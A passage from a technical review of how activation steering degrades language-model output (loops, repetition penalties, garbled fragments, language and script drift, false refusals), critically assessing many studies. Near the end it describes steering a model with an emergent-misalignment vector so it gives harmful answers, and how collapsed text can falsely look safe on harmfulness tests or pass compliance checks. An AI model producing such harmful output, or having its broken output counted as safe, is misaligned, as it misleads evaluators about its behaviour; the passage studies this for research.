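When a loop grows because each repeat makes the next more likely, the penalty can fix the cause by making the first few repeats less likely. In the toy example, if the logit of "E" is near 20, the penalty lowers its log-odds by about 1.8 after the first "E". The chance of a second "E" then falls from 27% to 6%, and a stray "E" becomes about eleven times less likely to grow into a run of three.

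On the direct route, the penalty mostly changes what the failure looks like. Suppose steering has fixed the logits at 20 for "E", 19.5 for "iff", 19.2 for "el" and at most 18 for everything else. Without a penalty, a model that always picks the most likely token would write "E" forever. With θ = 1.1, it writes "E", then "iff", then "el", because each token's logit drops below the next one's once the token has appeared. "E", now at 18.2, is then the most likely token again, so the model writes "Eiffel" once and repeats "E" forever. If sixty tokens had logits above 18.2, the model would write sixty different tokens before it looped. A short reply would then contain no repeated three-token windows but would still be gibberish.

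The penalty's strength also depends on an arbitrary offset in the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of the division. For example, logits of 20 and 15 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0. If the likelier token has already appeared, a penalty of θ = 1.1 narrows the gap from 5 to 3.2 in the first case and to 4.5 in the second. The same θ can therefore suppress loops in one model and barely affect them in another.

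In either case, the penalty affects later activations only by changing the text the model processes next. It also applies to words a normal answer needs to repeat, such as "the" or the name of a character in a story.

Results from Eshraghi and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell whether a repetition penalty fixes the damage from steering or only hides it. They combined a penalty of 1.1 with two other safeguards, one that restores each activation's original length after steering and one that limits how far it can point along the steering direction. On part of the Gemma toxicity test, using all three cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third of its previous level. They describe the steering as identical with and without the safeguards, but two of the safeguards alter the steered activation itself, and the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

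Without safeguards, the text had both high perplexity and frequent repeats. A pure loop has low perplexity, so this text was probably a mixture of loops and garbled passages. Every steered run in *Right Token, Right Time* also used the three safeguards, so its score of 0.09 for full steering measures the repetition that remained. Running the same prompts and strengths without the penalty would show how much looping it removed. Readers would still have to check whether the remaining text answered the prompt.

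## Grammatical breakdown and garbled text

People often call over-steered text "gibberish" when it neither loops nor stays on one topic, but the word covers faults that have little in common. Fluent nonsense has normal grammar but no sensible meaning. Broken syntax consists of real words that do not form sentences. In the most severe cases, the model writes fragments of words, symbols and stray punctuation.

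### Nonsense, broken syntax and fragments

Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a hurricane. The model continued its own output endlessly while a steering vector moved the text between calm and storm. At the height of one storm, it described a captain with "wrists cracking joints loose, ankles buckling knees". The phrase is structured like a normal list, but ankles cannot buckle knees.

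Another passage from the project starts with an ordinary clause about screaming men, breaks down into "sailors splash sailors sailor splash sailors sailors", and then repeats "sailors" again and again, despite a repetition penalty of 1.2. A single reply can therefore fail in several ways, one after another.

Steered text can break down into word fragments. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B an Indonesian sentence about an alarm clock, and its steered continuation included "bonononnebit of, amongonnebnebnebvitit".

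Fluent faults are the hardest to attribute to steering because unsteered models also produce them. In the *Typhoon* project, a judging model labelled 50% of passages degenerate without steering and 44% when a prompt asked for each storm level. The share was 65% when the software used one preselected steering setting for each storm level, and 58% when it generated several steered candidates and kept the one closest to the target. Text that drifted from Conrad's story was common under all four methods, while incoherent language increased most under the preselected settings.

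Much of the damage came from the model reading its own output. Garbled text makes more garbled text likely, just as repetition loops make more repetition likely. The judge rated 82% of passages clean when they followed ten clean passages, but only 28% when they followed ten degenerate ones.

Scoring scales often merge these faults. The judge in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) gives a fluency rating of 0 to incoherent text, severely ungrammatical text, looping phrases and replies that end mid-word. A fluent reply could therefore receive a zero if a fixed length limit cut its last word in half. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means the text is not valid English and 50 means the answer is confused and rambling. Fluent nonsense and mildly broken grammar could both score near 50.

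*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) makes a more useful distinction, rating "rerere banana moon qwerty" as incoherent and "The cat is sleep sleep the bed the bed" as partly coherent because a reader can still guess its meaning. Both examples are invented. The scale has no separate category for text that is grammatical but meaningless.

### Nine small models steered with emotions

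Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared how nine models break down when steered toward emotions such as happiness, hostility and desperation. One was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The other eight were the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models are base models, which have learned only to continue text, that have been trained further to follow requests.

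Jeong scaled each emotion vector to length 1, multiplied it by the length of the residual stream and by a strength between 0.005 and 0.05, and added it at every layer. The software always picked the most likely next token. A strength of 0.05 is a norm ratio of 0.05 at each layer, well below Louapre's threshold of about 0.5 at a single layer. But the added vectors all point the same way, so they add up over the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. If the model's activations lengthen in step with the layer number, as they do in Louapre's larger Llama model, the added vectors total about 0.7 of the final activation's length at a strength of 0.05, and about 0.07 at 0.005.

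An external language model then measured the perplexity of the texts. Jeong divided the perplexity at 0.05 by the perplexity at 0.005 and sorted the models into three regimes. "Surgical" steering changes the emotion and leaves the text coherent. In "repetitive collapse", the text repeats tokens, and in the "explosive" regime it becomes incoherent and its perplexity is very high.

| Model | Jeong's label | Ratio | Perplexity at 0.005 | Perplexity at 0.05 |
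|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | Explosive | 125 | 14.9 | 1,869.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | Explosive | 44 | 28.7 | 1,252.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | Explosive | 24 | 40.8 | 958.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | Explosive | 12 | 78.8 | 958.8 |
| GPT-2 | Surgical | 1.7 | 29.8 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | Surgical | 0.9 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | Repetitive | 0.6 | 39.8 | 25.1 |
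| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | Repetitive | 0.3 | 60.5 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | Surgical | 0.2 | 29.8 | 5.0 |

As they broke down, the base version of Llama 3.2 produced less predictable text and the two Gemma 3 models produced more predictable text. According to the scoring model, a typical token in Llama's text had a probability of about 1 in 15 at the weak setting and about 1 in 1,870 at the strong setting. Gemma 3's perplexity fell because its output consisted of predictable repeats such as "contentment contentment". Gemma 3 also made a much smaller error of the fragment type. When Jeong steered the instruction-tuned version away from calm, it wrote "hostous", apparently "hostile" with the wrong ending.

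### What the ratio cannot sort

Gemma 2 2B base does not fit the scheme. Its perplexity fell from 29.8 to 5.0, a steeper drop than in either Gemma 3 model, yet Jeong labels it surgical and the Gemma 3 models repetitive. The perplexity ratio alone cannot explain these labels, and Jeong states no cutoff between the regimes. Jeong presumably assigned the labels by reading the texts.

A perplexity of 5.0 is at least a reason to look for loops. If the first half of a reply has the usual perplexity of 29.8 and the second half is a loop in which each token has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a perplexity of about 5.8. The text may instead have been simple and predictable, and counting repeated three-token windows would distinguish the two. Jeong's suggestion that steering can improve the coherence of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 is doubtful for the same reason, since the model's perplexity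 fell only from 47.5 to 41.4 and a few repeats could cause that.

Jeong's other check does not settle the question. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 pairs of texts, but it may well label repetitive text such as "contentment contentment" as joyful.

The ratio also depends heavily on the perplexity at the weak setting. Llama base has by far the largest ratio partly because its perplexity there was the lowest of the nine. If it had started at Qwen base's 78.8, its ratio would have been 24. The two Qwen models have the same perplexity at 0.05, so either both wrote the same text or one of the figures is a copying error. Jeong does not report how many texts each figure covers.

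The paper attributes the regimes to architecture rather than size, but each family appears at only one size, so the design cannot separate the two. Jeong also suggests that the Gemma 3 models repeat themselves because a model with 1 billion parameters has little capacity, but GPT-2 is about an eighth of that size and stayed coherent. GPT-2 may have had an easier test because it has only 12 layers, so by the same estimate its pushes add up to about a third of the final activation's length. That explanation does not work for Gemma 2 2B, whose 26 layers give it nearly the same total as Llama.

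Always choosing the most likely token encourages loops. Random sampling might have stopped some models from repeating themselves, but it probably would not have prevented the damage. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering verb tense, repeated its tests with sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and found no consistent effect on how often the output degenerated.

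### Steering every neuron, or steering too hard

Laurent and colleagues describe two ways that steering can lead to garbled text. They built sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words, either in English only or in eleven languages, and used them to steer the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The models continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer" for up to 128 tokens.

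In early trials, the researchers added the vector to every neuron (every entry in the activation). This dense steering produced no output they could evaluate, even at strengths of 0.5 and below. For an English sentence about a computer, Llama produced "TheLG-HeCJHG-4HEL-200D-Question-Question-" at 0.5. Qwen produced only line breaks for a German one at 0.2.

The researchers then used a classifier to pick out the few neurons that best separated positive from negative words, and steered only those. The models now wrote usable text at a strength of 0.5. Collapse returned at 0.75 and above, mostly with the English vector, which broke many of the non-English continuations. The sweep tested only 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, so collapse begins somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75. The vector built from eleven languages was shorter and caused less collapse.

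At a strength of 1.0, with prompts in Javanese, each model broke in its own way:

| Model | Part of the output | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | "d-r-s-s2 - ing - er or" | Fragments and symbols |
| Qwen3 4B | "Nak Dak Dakakakak, Dak Dak Dak D" | Looping fragments |
| Llama 3.2 3B | "But I. Not. I. I. Not." | Real words, broken syntax |

The kind of gibberish is not enough to identify the cause, because dense steering and excess strength both produced fragments, and excess strength alone produced all three results in the table.

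The two causes may be less separate than Laurent and colleagues suggest. They argue that dense steering adds noise to the parts of the model that handle basic syntax, but their dense vectors were also 10 to 20 times longer than the selected parts. In Qwen, the full English vector had a length of somewhat under 1,150 at its peak, while the selected part stayed below 50. A dense push at 0.2 was thus more than 200 units long and a selective push at 1.0 was under 50, so the dense push was more than four times as strong at each layer despite its lower setting. However, the dense examples steered only five layers and the others steered all of them, which complicates the comparison in the other direction.

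Shortening the dense vector to match the selective one would separate the two causes. The researchers matched the lengths when they compared the English and multilingual vectors, but not for dense steering. A different control suggests that length is only part of the explanation. They steered Gemma in Hausa at the same layers and with the same number of neurons, but chose the neurons at random. Of 100 continuations, 16% had the right sentiment in the right language, against 56% with the selected neurons. Steering the random neurons often led to gibberish or a change of language.

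A few unusual neurons might cause most of the harm. Saha and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that a small number of outlier entries and weights can dominate a model's behaviour, and that corrupting them can destroy it. Steering every neuron is bound to disturb these outliers, whereas steering a selected few may avoid them. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Where the word fragments may come from

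One hypothesis is that word fragments appear because strong steering disrupts how the model builds words from tokens. Qwen3, for example, splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence". In ordinary text, the activation strongly favours the piece that completes the word. Strong steering gives the later layers activations unlike those in training. If their contributions stop favouring any particular token, thousands of unrelated tokens end up with similar logits. Small disturbances then determine the next token, which will often be a fragment that doesn't complete a word.

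Flat logits alone do not explain the published examples. Laurent and colleagues sampled only from Qwen's 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Jeong always took the most likely one. The fragments must therefore have risen to the top of the ranking, and slightly flattening the logits would not move them there.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts that strong steering concentrates probability on a few tokens, some of which can be word fragments, rather than producing flat scores. The Qwen output quoted at the start of this section fits that prediction fairly well, since it reuses a few pieces, including "neb", "bon" and "it".

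The entropy of the next-token distribution would tell the two explanations apart. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

The sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary. Raising e to the power of H gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty. The table shows three invented cases with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In the first two, the right token has the highest probability and all the others are equally likely.

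| Case | Chance of the right token | Entropy | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right token's logit leads by 15 | 97% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Right token's logit leads by 10 | 18% | 9.9 | about 20,000 |
| Four fragments share all the probability | 0% | 1.4 | 4 |

The perplexity of the finished text cannot replace this measurement, because it shows how improbable the text is under another model. Llama's perplexity of 1,869.8 could occur even if the steered model gave a probability near 1 to each strange token it wrote.

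Some steering software already computes entropy. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) chooses a separate strength for each input and guards against the concentrated case with an entropy term that discourages the output distribution from collapsing. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives indirect support for the high-entropy case. After further training, a model's outputs became largely meaningless tokens, with high entropy at nearly every position. That training did not involve steering, and the high entropy may have come directly from entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for spreading its probability.

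An experimenter would need to record entropy at the first garbled token, before the garbled text can affect it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found directions in activation space that track how surprising the latest token was, and steering toward higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction. If over-steered models respond in the same way, one garbled fragment could raise the entropy of every later prediction, even if the fragment itself came from a low-entropy distribution.

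## Switches of language and script

Over-steered text can also drift into another language or script. A model answering in English may insert a Chinese word, finish the sentence in Spanish or start using emoji. In language steering, the experimenter causes such a switch deliberately, using a vector built from the difference between two languages.

Researchers have far more evidence on deliberate steering of language than on unintended drift. One steering study covers 1.26 million generated texts, whereas the clearest published examples of drift are a few Chinese phrases and some emoji from a study of emotions. The steering experiments still help to explain drift, because they show where a model's output language is determined and what happens when someone disrupts that process.

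### How a model settles on a language

Researchers often study multilingual models with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activations to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used it on four open models as they wrote in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" did not first appear in English. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of the words Gemma 2 27B wrote, but for only 41% of those Aya-23 35B wrote. Aya-23 35B was trained on 23 languages.

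The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. Training fits the unembedding to final-layer activations, so an English word may only be the nearest label for a middle-layer activation that belongs to no language. Steering gives stronger evidence of English's role. Schut and colleagues built vectors for topics such as animals from text in several languages, and counted steering as successful when the sentence contained the topic word and had not collapsed. Vectors built from English text generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. Vectors for the same topic from different languages were fairly similar, and the language of the source text accounted for part of the remaining difference. Languages therefore seem to largely share a direction for each topic, with a partly separate component for the language.

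SAE features show a similar division between layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B, out of about two million, that respond mainly to one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by at least nine of the languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

These language features also respond to the surrounding text. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was more active on these nouns than when they stood alone, and the features for the nouns' own languages were less active. The shift was larger for French, which is closer to Spanish. This suggests that a switch of language can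 sustain itself, much as a repetition loop can, because each foreign word makes the context for the next word more foreign.

### Steering along a language axis

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested deliberate switches between English and Chinese and between English and Spanish. The models were Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16. For each language pair, Srivastav recorded activations for 20,000 translated sentence pairs from United Nations documents and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Of the top 150 directions at each layer, Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages, and steered one layer at a time:

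h ← h + α·Δ·d

Here d is the language direction, with length 1, and Δ is the average distance between English and Chinese activations along it. A strength of 1 therefore moves an English activation toward Chinese by Δ, and a strength of 5 moves it by 5Δ.

The English–Chinese tests used 500 sentence pairs. The table gives the average share of Chinese characters in Qwen's replies.

| Prompt | What the software did | Share of Chinese characters |
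|---|---|---|
| English | No steering | 0.000 |
| English | Toward Chinese, layer 18, α = 5 | 0.994 |
| English | Random direction, same length and layer | 0.027 |
| Chinese | No steering | 0.890 |
| Chinese | Toward English, layer 18 | 0.001 |
| Chinese | Random direction, same length and layer | 0.866 |
| Chinese | Language direction removed at layer 24 | 0.176 |

The random vectors show that adding a vector of this size does not by itself turn English into Chinese. If the average covers all 500 prompts, a share of 0.027 could mean about 13 replies entirely in Chinese or a few characters in many more. But the measure counts only Chinese characters, so a random vector that produced Thai or gibberish would also score near zero. Replies to the Chinese prompts are a better check on drift in general. They stayed almost as Chinese under random vectors as without steering, so few can have changed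 to another script.

Llama was less stable. Srivastav reports that random vectors caused partial language drift in its late layers, but gives no figure or sample and does not name the languages that appeared. Srivastav attributes this to the model's smaller size, but the two models also come from different developers and differ in depth, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

The best layer for steering depended on the language pair and the direction of the switch. Qwen switched from English to Chinese most reliably at layers 17 to 23. It was hard to switch at layer 12, where a sample steered at α = 3 stayed in English, but switching from Chinese to English did not have this problem. Switching from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21. The usable norm ratio for Chinese was about 0.1 to 0.4, somewhat below the ratio at which Louapre's Eiffel Tower model began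 to fail. Srivastav suggests, but did not test, that Qwen turns meaning into the grammar of a particular language at layer 12. Llama had no equivalent layer.

### Loops at the last layer

Steering the last layer made nearly all of Qwen's output Chinese at every strength above zero, but the output often became a repetition loop. Llama's last layer behaved the same way. Srivastav overstates the problem in describing these layers as traps that consistently collapse, since the paper lists Qwen's last layer at α = 0.5 among its good settings. That setting had a Chinese share of 0.981 and the lowest repetition rate of the four listed, and its printed reply reads more smoothly than the one from layer 17.

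The last layer therefore has only a narrow usable range, at low strengths, probably because no later layer can adjust to the change before it reaches the unembedding. The range may be narrower than the printed samples suggest, because they stop after a few dozen tokens and would not show loops that start later.

Steering that successfully switches the language can also change the content of a reply. One steered Spanish reply in Srivastav's paper begins with "Esper", a broken form of "Espero" ("I hope"), and asks what the user wants to know instead of discussing the statement in the prompt. Srivastav nevertheless concludes that steering preserves meaning. In another example, Llama refused to respond to a Spanish sentence about mice that used to be diabetic. Steered toward English at layer 5, it still refused, but mentioned the abuse or neglect of children. At layer 9 and a lower strength,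 it asked for more context instead of refusing. Srivastav calls the mouse sentence a harmful query and treats the refusal at layer 5 as evidence that language and safety behaviour are separate. The sentence is harmless, and one example with three different outcomes cannot support that conclusion.

### Changing the script but keeping the language

Many languages have more than one written form. Hindi, for example, is written in both Devanagari, its traditional script, and Latin letters. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) used such languages to separate script from language in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 900 Hindi and Arabic sentences in both their traditional script and Latin letters, subtracted the average activations for one script from those for the other, and added the resulting vector at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding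 the vector at a strength of 0.25 usually changed the script of the reply and largely preserved its content. For example, when asked about time management in Hindi written in Devanagari, the model gave advice in Hindi written in Latin letters.

The researchers then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and applied the result to languages not used to build it. The vector toward Latin script usually worked for scripts as different as Greek, Thai and Cyrillic. The opposite vector was less predictable. Polish replies sometimes drifted into Cyrillic, Indonesian ones into Thai script and French ones into Arabic script.

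This result is partly deliberate steering and partly drift, since the experimenters steered toward a non-Latin script but did not choose which one. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the vector encodes only "Latin versus non-Latin". If so, the model must get the particular script from elsewhere, perhaps from associations in its training data. For example, several languages related to Polish use Cyrillic, and French often appears alongside Arabic in North Africa. A vector can therefore produce a script that looks unrelated to the prompt without damaging the model in general.

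Changing the script may also change the language. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked in Marathi, an Indian language that also uses Devanagari, for a short story. Without intervention, it began a story in Marathi. When the researchers replaced the outputs of ten attention heads with those from a run in Latin script, it wrote the story in romanised Hindi. The steering may not have caused the switch to Hindi, because the unsteered model also answered the romanised Marathi request in Hindi.

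### Falling back to English and Latin script

Removing the language signal from a model's activations can shift its output strongly from Chinese toward English. At each token, Srivastav set the activation's position along the language direction to the average, so that it no longer leaned toward either language. When Qwen was answering Chinese prompts, this had no effect in the early and middle layers, but at the last layer it cut the share of Chinese characters from 0.890 to 0.176. In Llama, the share fell from 0.934 to 0.26. Srivastav argues that English is the default because it dominates the training data of both models.

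The results only partly support the abstract's claim that a model without its language signal returns to English whatever the prompt. Some Chinese remained, and Srivastav acknowledges that removing a single direction does not completely suppress a language, particularly Spanish. The share of Chinese characters also cannot show whether the rest of the text was good English or a repetitive loop.

A weaker version of the same fallback occurs with script. Gurgurov and colleagues found a small set of attention heads in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B that promote non-Latin scripts. Copying the activations of five of these heads from a Devanagari run into a Latin one changed the script on all 70 test prompts when done at every token, but on 36% when done only at the first token. The model apparently selects the script repeatedly as it writes. Silencing the top ten heads during replies to non-Latin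 prompts changed 20% of the replies to Latin script, while silencing them on Latin prompts never caused the opposite change.

Schut and colleagues saw a similar preference when they blended activations for the same question in two languages. The models stayed about as accurate as they were in the original languages, but they tended to answer in English.

### Half-switched sentences

Several experiments that deliberately steered a model from one language toward another produced text that changed language partway through. When Srivastav steered Qwen from Chinese toward English at layer 12, one reply began in Chinese, gave Bob Dylan's name in Chinese and then in English, and continued in English with "was awarded the Nobel Prize". A reply steered from Spanish toward English began "La statement you provided", with only the article in Spanish. In Llama, weak steering gave a Spanish reply with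 stray English words, such as "clarify" in a Spanish question. At twice the strength, the whole reply was in English.

Steering in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* produced similar mixtures. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B no prompt, added the features for one language across all layers and generated 100 texts per setting. With stronger steering, more of the texts contained the target language, but more were also incoherent. Most of the printed examples begin with an English request for Python code and change language within a sentence or two. In the Spanish example, the model wrote "Precipitación by City", continued in English and then returned to Spanish. With German features, it kept the code in English and wrote the code's output message in German.

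The last example suggests that the surrounding text can keep some words from switching language. After the start of a line of Python, an English keyword is so likely that moderate steering cannot displace it, while a message inside quotation marks could be in any language. English names may instead trigger a switch to English, as in the Bob Dylan reply, because they are a natural place for it to start. Moderate steering toward a language can also produce mixed sentences, so they are a poor sign of severe damage.

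### Chinese words and emoji under emotion steering

The best-documented drift comes from Jeong's comparison of nine small models steered toward emotions. In the two Qwen2.5 1.5B models, the output began to include Chinese at strengths of 0.03 and above. Jeong lists three examples:

| Steered emotion | Meaning of the Chinese text |
|---|---|
| Desperate | Found or searched |
| Hostile | Invade |
| Happy | Finally arrived |

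None of these phrases translates the emotion word. The model did not write *juéwàng*, an ordinary Chinese word for "desperate". Jeong concludes that the vectors encode what an emotion involves, such as searching or attacking, rather than its name. Three phrases are weak support for this idea. A reader who knows the emotion can link it to many phrases, and "finally arrived" could just as well describe a late train. Even a reader who did not know which emotion went with which phrase would have a one in six chance of matching all three correctly by guessing.

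The sample is also small, covering one model family and four emotions. The base and instruction-tuned versions did not show the same pattern, and Jeong treats that difference as preliminary.

The Chinese appeared as Qwen's text was breaking down, with perplexities above 2,400, and the switch itself may have raised those scores. If the scoring model was poor at predicting Chinese, it would have given even a coherent Chinese sentence a high perplexity. The scores therefore can't be used to judge whether the Chinese was coherent.

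When Jeong steered Gemma 3 1B toward happiness, only the instruction-tuned version produced emoji. A plausible reason is that instruction tuning includes friendly chat, in which cheerful messages often contain emoji, but nobody has tested this. Jeong warns that this kind of drift could get past safety filters that check text in only one language.

### Using steering to prevent a switch

Unsteered multilingual models also change language when they should not, and some researchers use steering to stop them. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, steered the last two layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B to keep their output in English. Their method changes each activation in proportion to its position p along the language direction v, measured from the average over both languages:

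h ← h + s·p·v

Steering moves an activation from position p to (1 + s)·p, so s = −1 removes its language component. Most of the best values of s were between −2.2 and −5, which push the activation well past the middle. With s = −3.7, an activation 10 units toward Spanish ends up 27 units toward English. Taken literally, the formula would also move an activation from 10 units toward English to 27 units toward Spanish. Because the software steers two layers in a row, some activations may cross the middle twice, which may be one reason the method is so sensitive to s.

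For the main test, the researchers took short extracts from TED talks, kept the first half in English and had a language model translate the second half. Llama then continued 500 such extracts for each language. The table shows how much the continuations mixed languages, on an index that was 0.02 when the input was entirely in English. The two steered columns differ in how the researchers chose s.

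| Language of the second half | No steering | s chosen to match English next-token predictions | s chosen to reduce mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The index behind these excellent scores cannot distinguish good English from an English loop. With the value of s that gave Russian its score of 0.02, one continuation consisted of "first year of the first year of the first year". Goncharov and colleagues warn that small changes in strength can turn fluent mixed-language text into loops like this one. Most of the values they chose to reduce mixing were −5, the strongest they tried, which made such loops more likely. They do not report how many continuations looped, so the table overstates the benefit by an unknown amount. Both their study and Srivastav's found loops when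 steering at the end of the network.

The method barely worked for Hindi in Qwen. The best value of s there was +5, which pushes activations further in the direction they already lean. The researchers suspect that the direction they found mainly captured something other than language. A vector labelled as a language vector may therefore not control the language of the output.

### Three explanations of drift

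A vector for a concept may raise the probability of words for that concept in every language. This is plausible if a topic's direction is largely shared across languages, as Schut and colleagues found. If this is the cause, the foreign words should be translations of the steered concept or closely related to it, and a random vector should not produce them.

Strong steering might instead damage the signal that keeps a reply in its language. If so, the text should return to the model's default language, whatever the vector represents. Since the default appears to be English, this drift would not show up in most steering experiments, which use English prompts.

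If the damage is more general, a mixture of tokens from unrelated scripts should appear. For example, if half of a model's non-Latin tokens are Chinese and the damage makes all non-Latin tokens equally likely, the chance that ten stray non-Latin tokens are all Chinese is about 1 in 1,000.

The table compares the main cases with these predictions.

| Case | Words for the steered concept | Return to a default | General damage |
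|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese phrases in emotion-steered Qwen | Partly fits | Poor fit | Possible |
| Emoji in Gemma steered toward happiness | Fits | Poor fit | Unlikely |
| Language direction removed at the last layer | Does not apply | Fits | Possible |
| Random vectors in Llama's late layers | Does not fit | Possible | Possible |

The Chinese phrases are the hardest to explain. They are related to the steered emotions but are not translations of them, so they fit only a loose version of the first explanation in the table. The default explanation fits poorly, because the prompts were in English and Srivastav found that a newer Qwen model falls back to English. General damage would explain why the phrases appeared only at high strength, but Jeong reports no other scripts. Uneven damage could still favour Chinese, because Chinese probably makes up much of Qwen's training data and its tokens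 may need only a small push to become the most likely output.

The emoji fit the concept explanation best, since a smiling face expresses happiness about as directly as a word does. They also appeared with only one of the steered emotions. However, Jeong does not list which emoji the model used, and unrelated symbols would weaken this explanation.

Random vectors represent no concept, so a concept cannot explain the drift they caused in Llama. A switch from Chinese to English would fit the default explanation, while a switch to several scripts would fit general damage. Srivastav does not say which happened. Laurent and colleagues' experiment in Hausa leaves the same question open, since steering randomly chosen neurons in Gemma often caused gibberish or a change of language.

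An experimenter could separate the three explanations by steering the same prompts in English and in another language, with an emotion vector and with random vectors of the same length. They could then record the script of every token and the position of the first foreign one. The first foreign token matters most because Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the changed context alone may produce the later ones.

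## Refusals, early endings and non-sequiturs

Some over-steered replies are grammatical and in the right language but do not answer the prompt. Automatic scoring often treats these replies alike, although they have different causes.

### Four outcomes that are easily confused

A refusal is an understandable statement that the model will not or cannot help. It is a false refusal if the request is harmless and the unsteered model answers it. A near-empty answer has too little text to mean anything. A non-sequitur is a fluent answer to some other question. In an interruption, the model comments on its own text or corrects it, and may then return to the task. The table gives invented replies to "How do I tie my shoes?"

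| Outcome | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| False refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with dangerous activities." |
| Near-empty answer | "The" |
| Non-sequitur | A clear recipe for boiled eggs |
| Interruption | "First boil the water. Wait, you asked about shoes. Cross the laces and..." |

A harmfulness classifier would pass all four replies. A search for apologetic phrases would find the false refusal, but it would also catch replies that apologize and then help. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) counts the two separately for prompts where the developer's instructions contradict the user's. Without steering, 1.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were bare refusals, and another 5.2% opened like a refusal but then did the task. Counting every reply that opened like a refusal would put the refusal rate at 6.9%.

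Unsteered models also comment on their instructions. In 34.3% of its replies, Gemma 3 27B remarked on the contradiction in its instructions. Experimenters therefore need unsteered replies to the same prompts before attributing refusals or self-commentary to a steering vector.

Steering can raise the logit of any token, including the special token that ends a reply, so it can cause near-empty answers. If the end token had a 5% chance at every step, about half of all replies would stop within 14 tokens. This could produce the truncation collapse that the workshop study of Llama 3.1 8B describes, without the model refusing anything.

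### When broken text looks safe

A collapsed model can appear safer on tests that count harmful answers, just as it can appear less toxic on toxicity classifiers. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the copy's and steered the original model with the difference. The steered model gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers counted an answer only if a judging model rated it harmful and gave it a coherence score above 50 out of 100.

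At a strength of 1, the model gave such answers to 0.3% of 313 harmful requests. The share rose to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and to zero at 5. Cao and colleagues warn against reading this drop as a return to safe behaviour. The model's average coherence score fell from 94 at a strength of 1 to 4.3 at 5, where only 4 of the 313 replies passed the coherence threshold.

The warning also applies to a reply that consists of one repeated marker or almost no text, which contains no harmful instructions but is not a refusal. Refusals have to be counted directly, as a share of all replies. If all four coherent replies at a strength of 5 had been refusals, they would have made up 100% of the coherent replies but only 1.3% of all replies.

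Automatic checks can also count broken text as a success. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' steering tests, such checks found that 27.6% of 768 replies followed the developer's instruction, yet 98.3% of all the replies were repetition loops. At most 13 replies were not loops, so at least 199 of the 212 apparent successes were. The researchers therefore first filter the replies for quality and calculate success only among those that pass.

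### Steering that makes a model refuse

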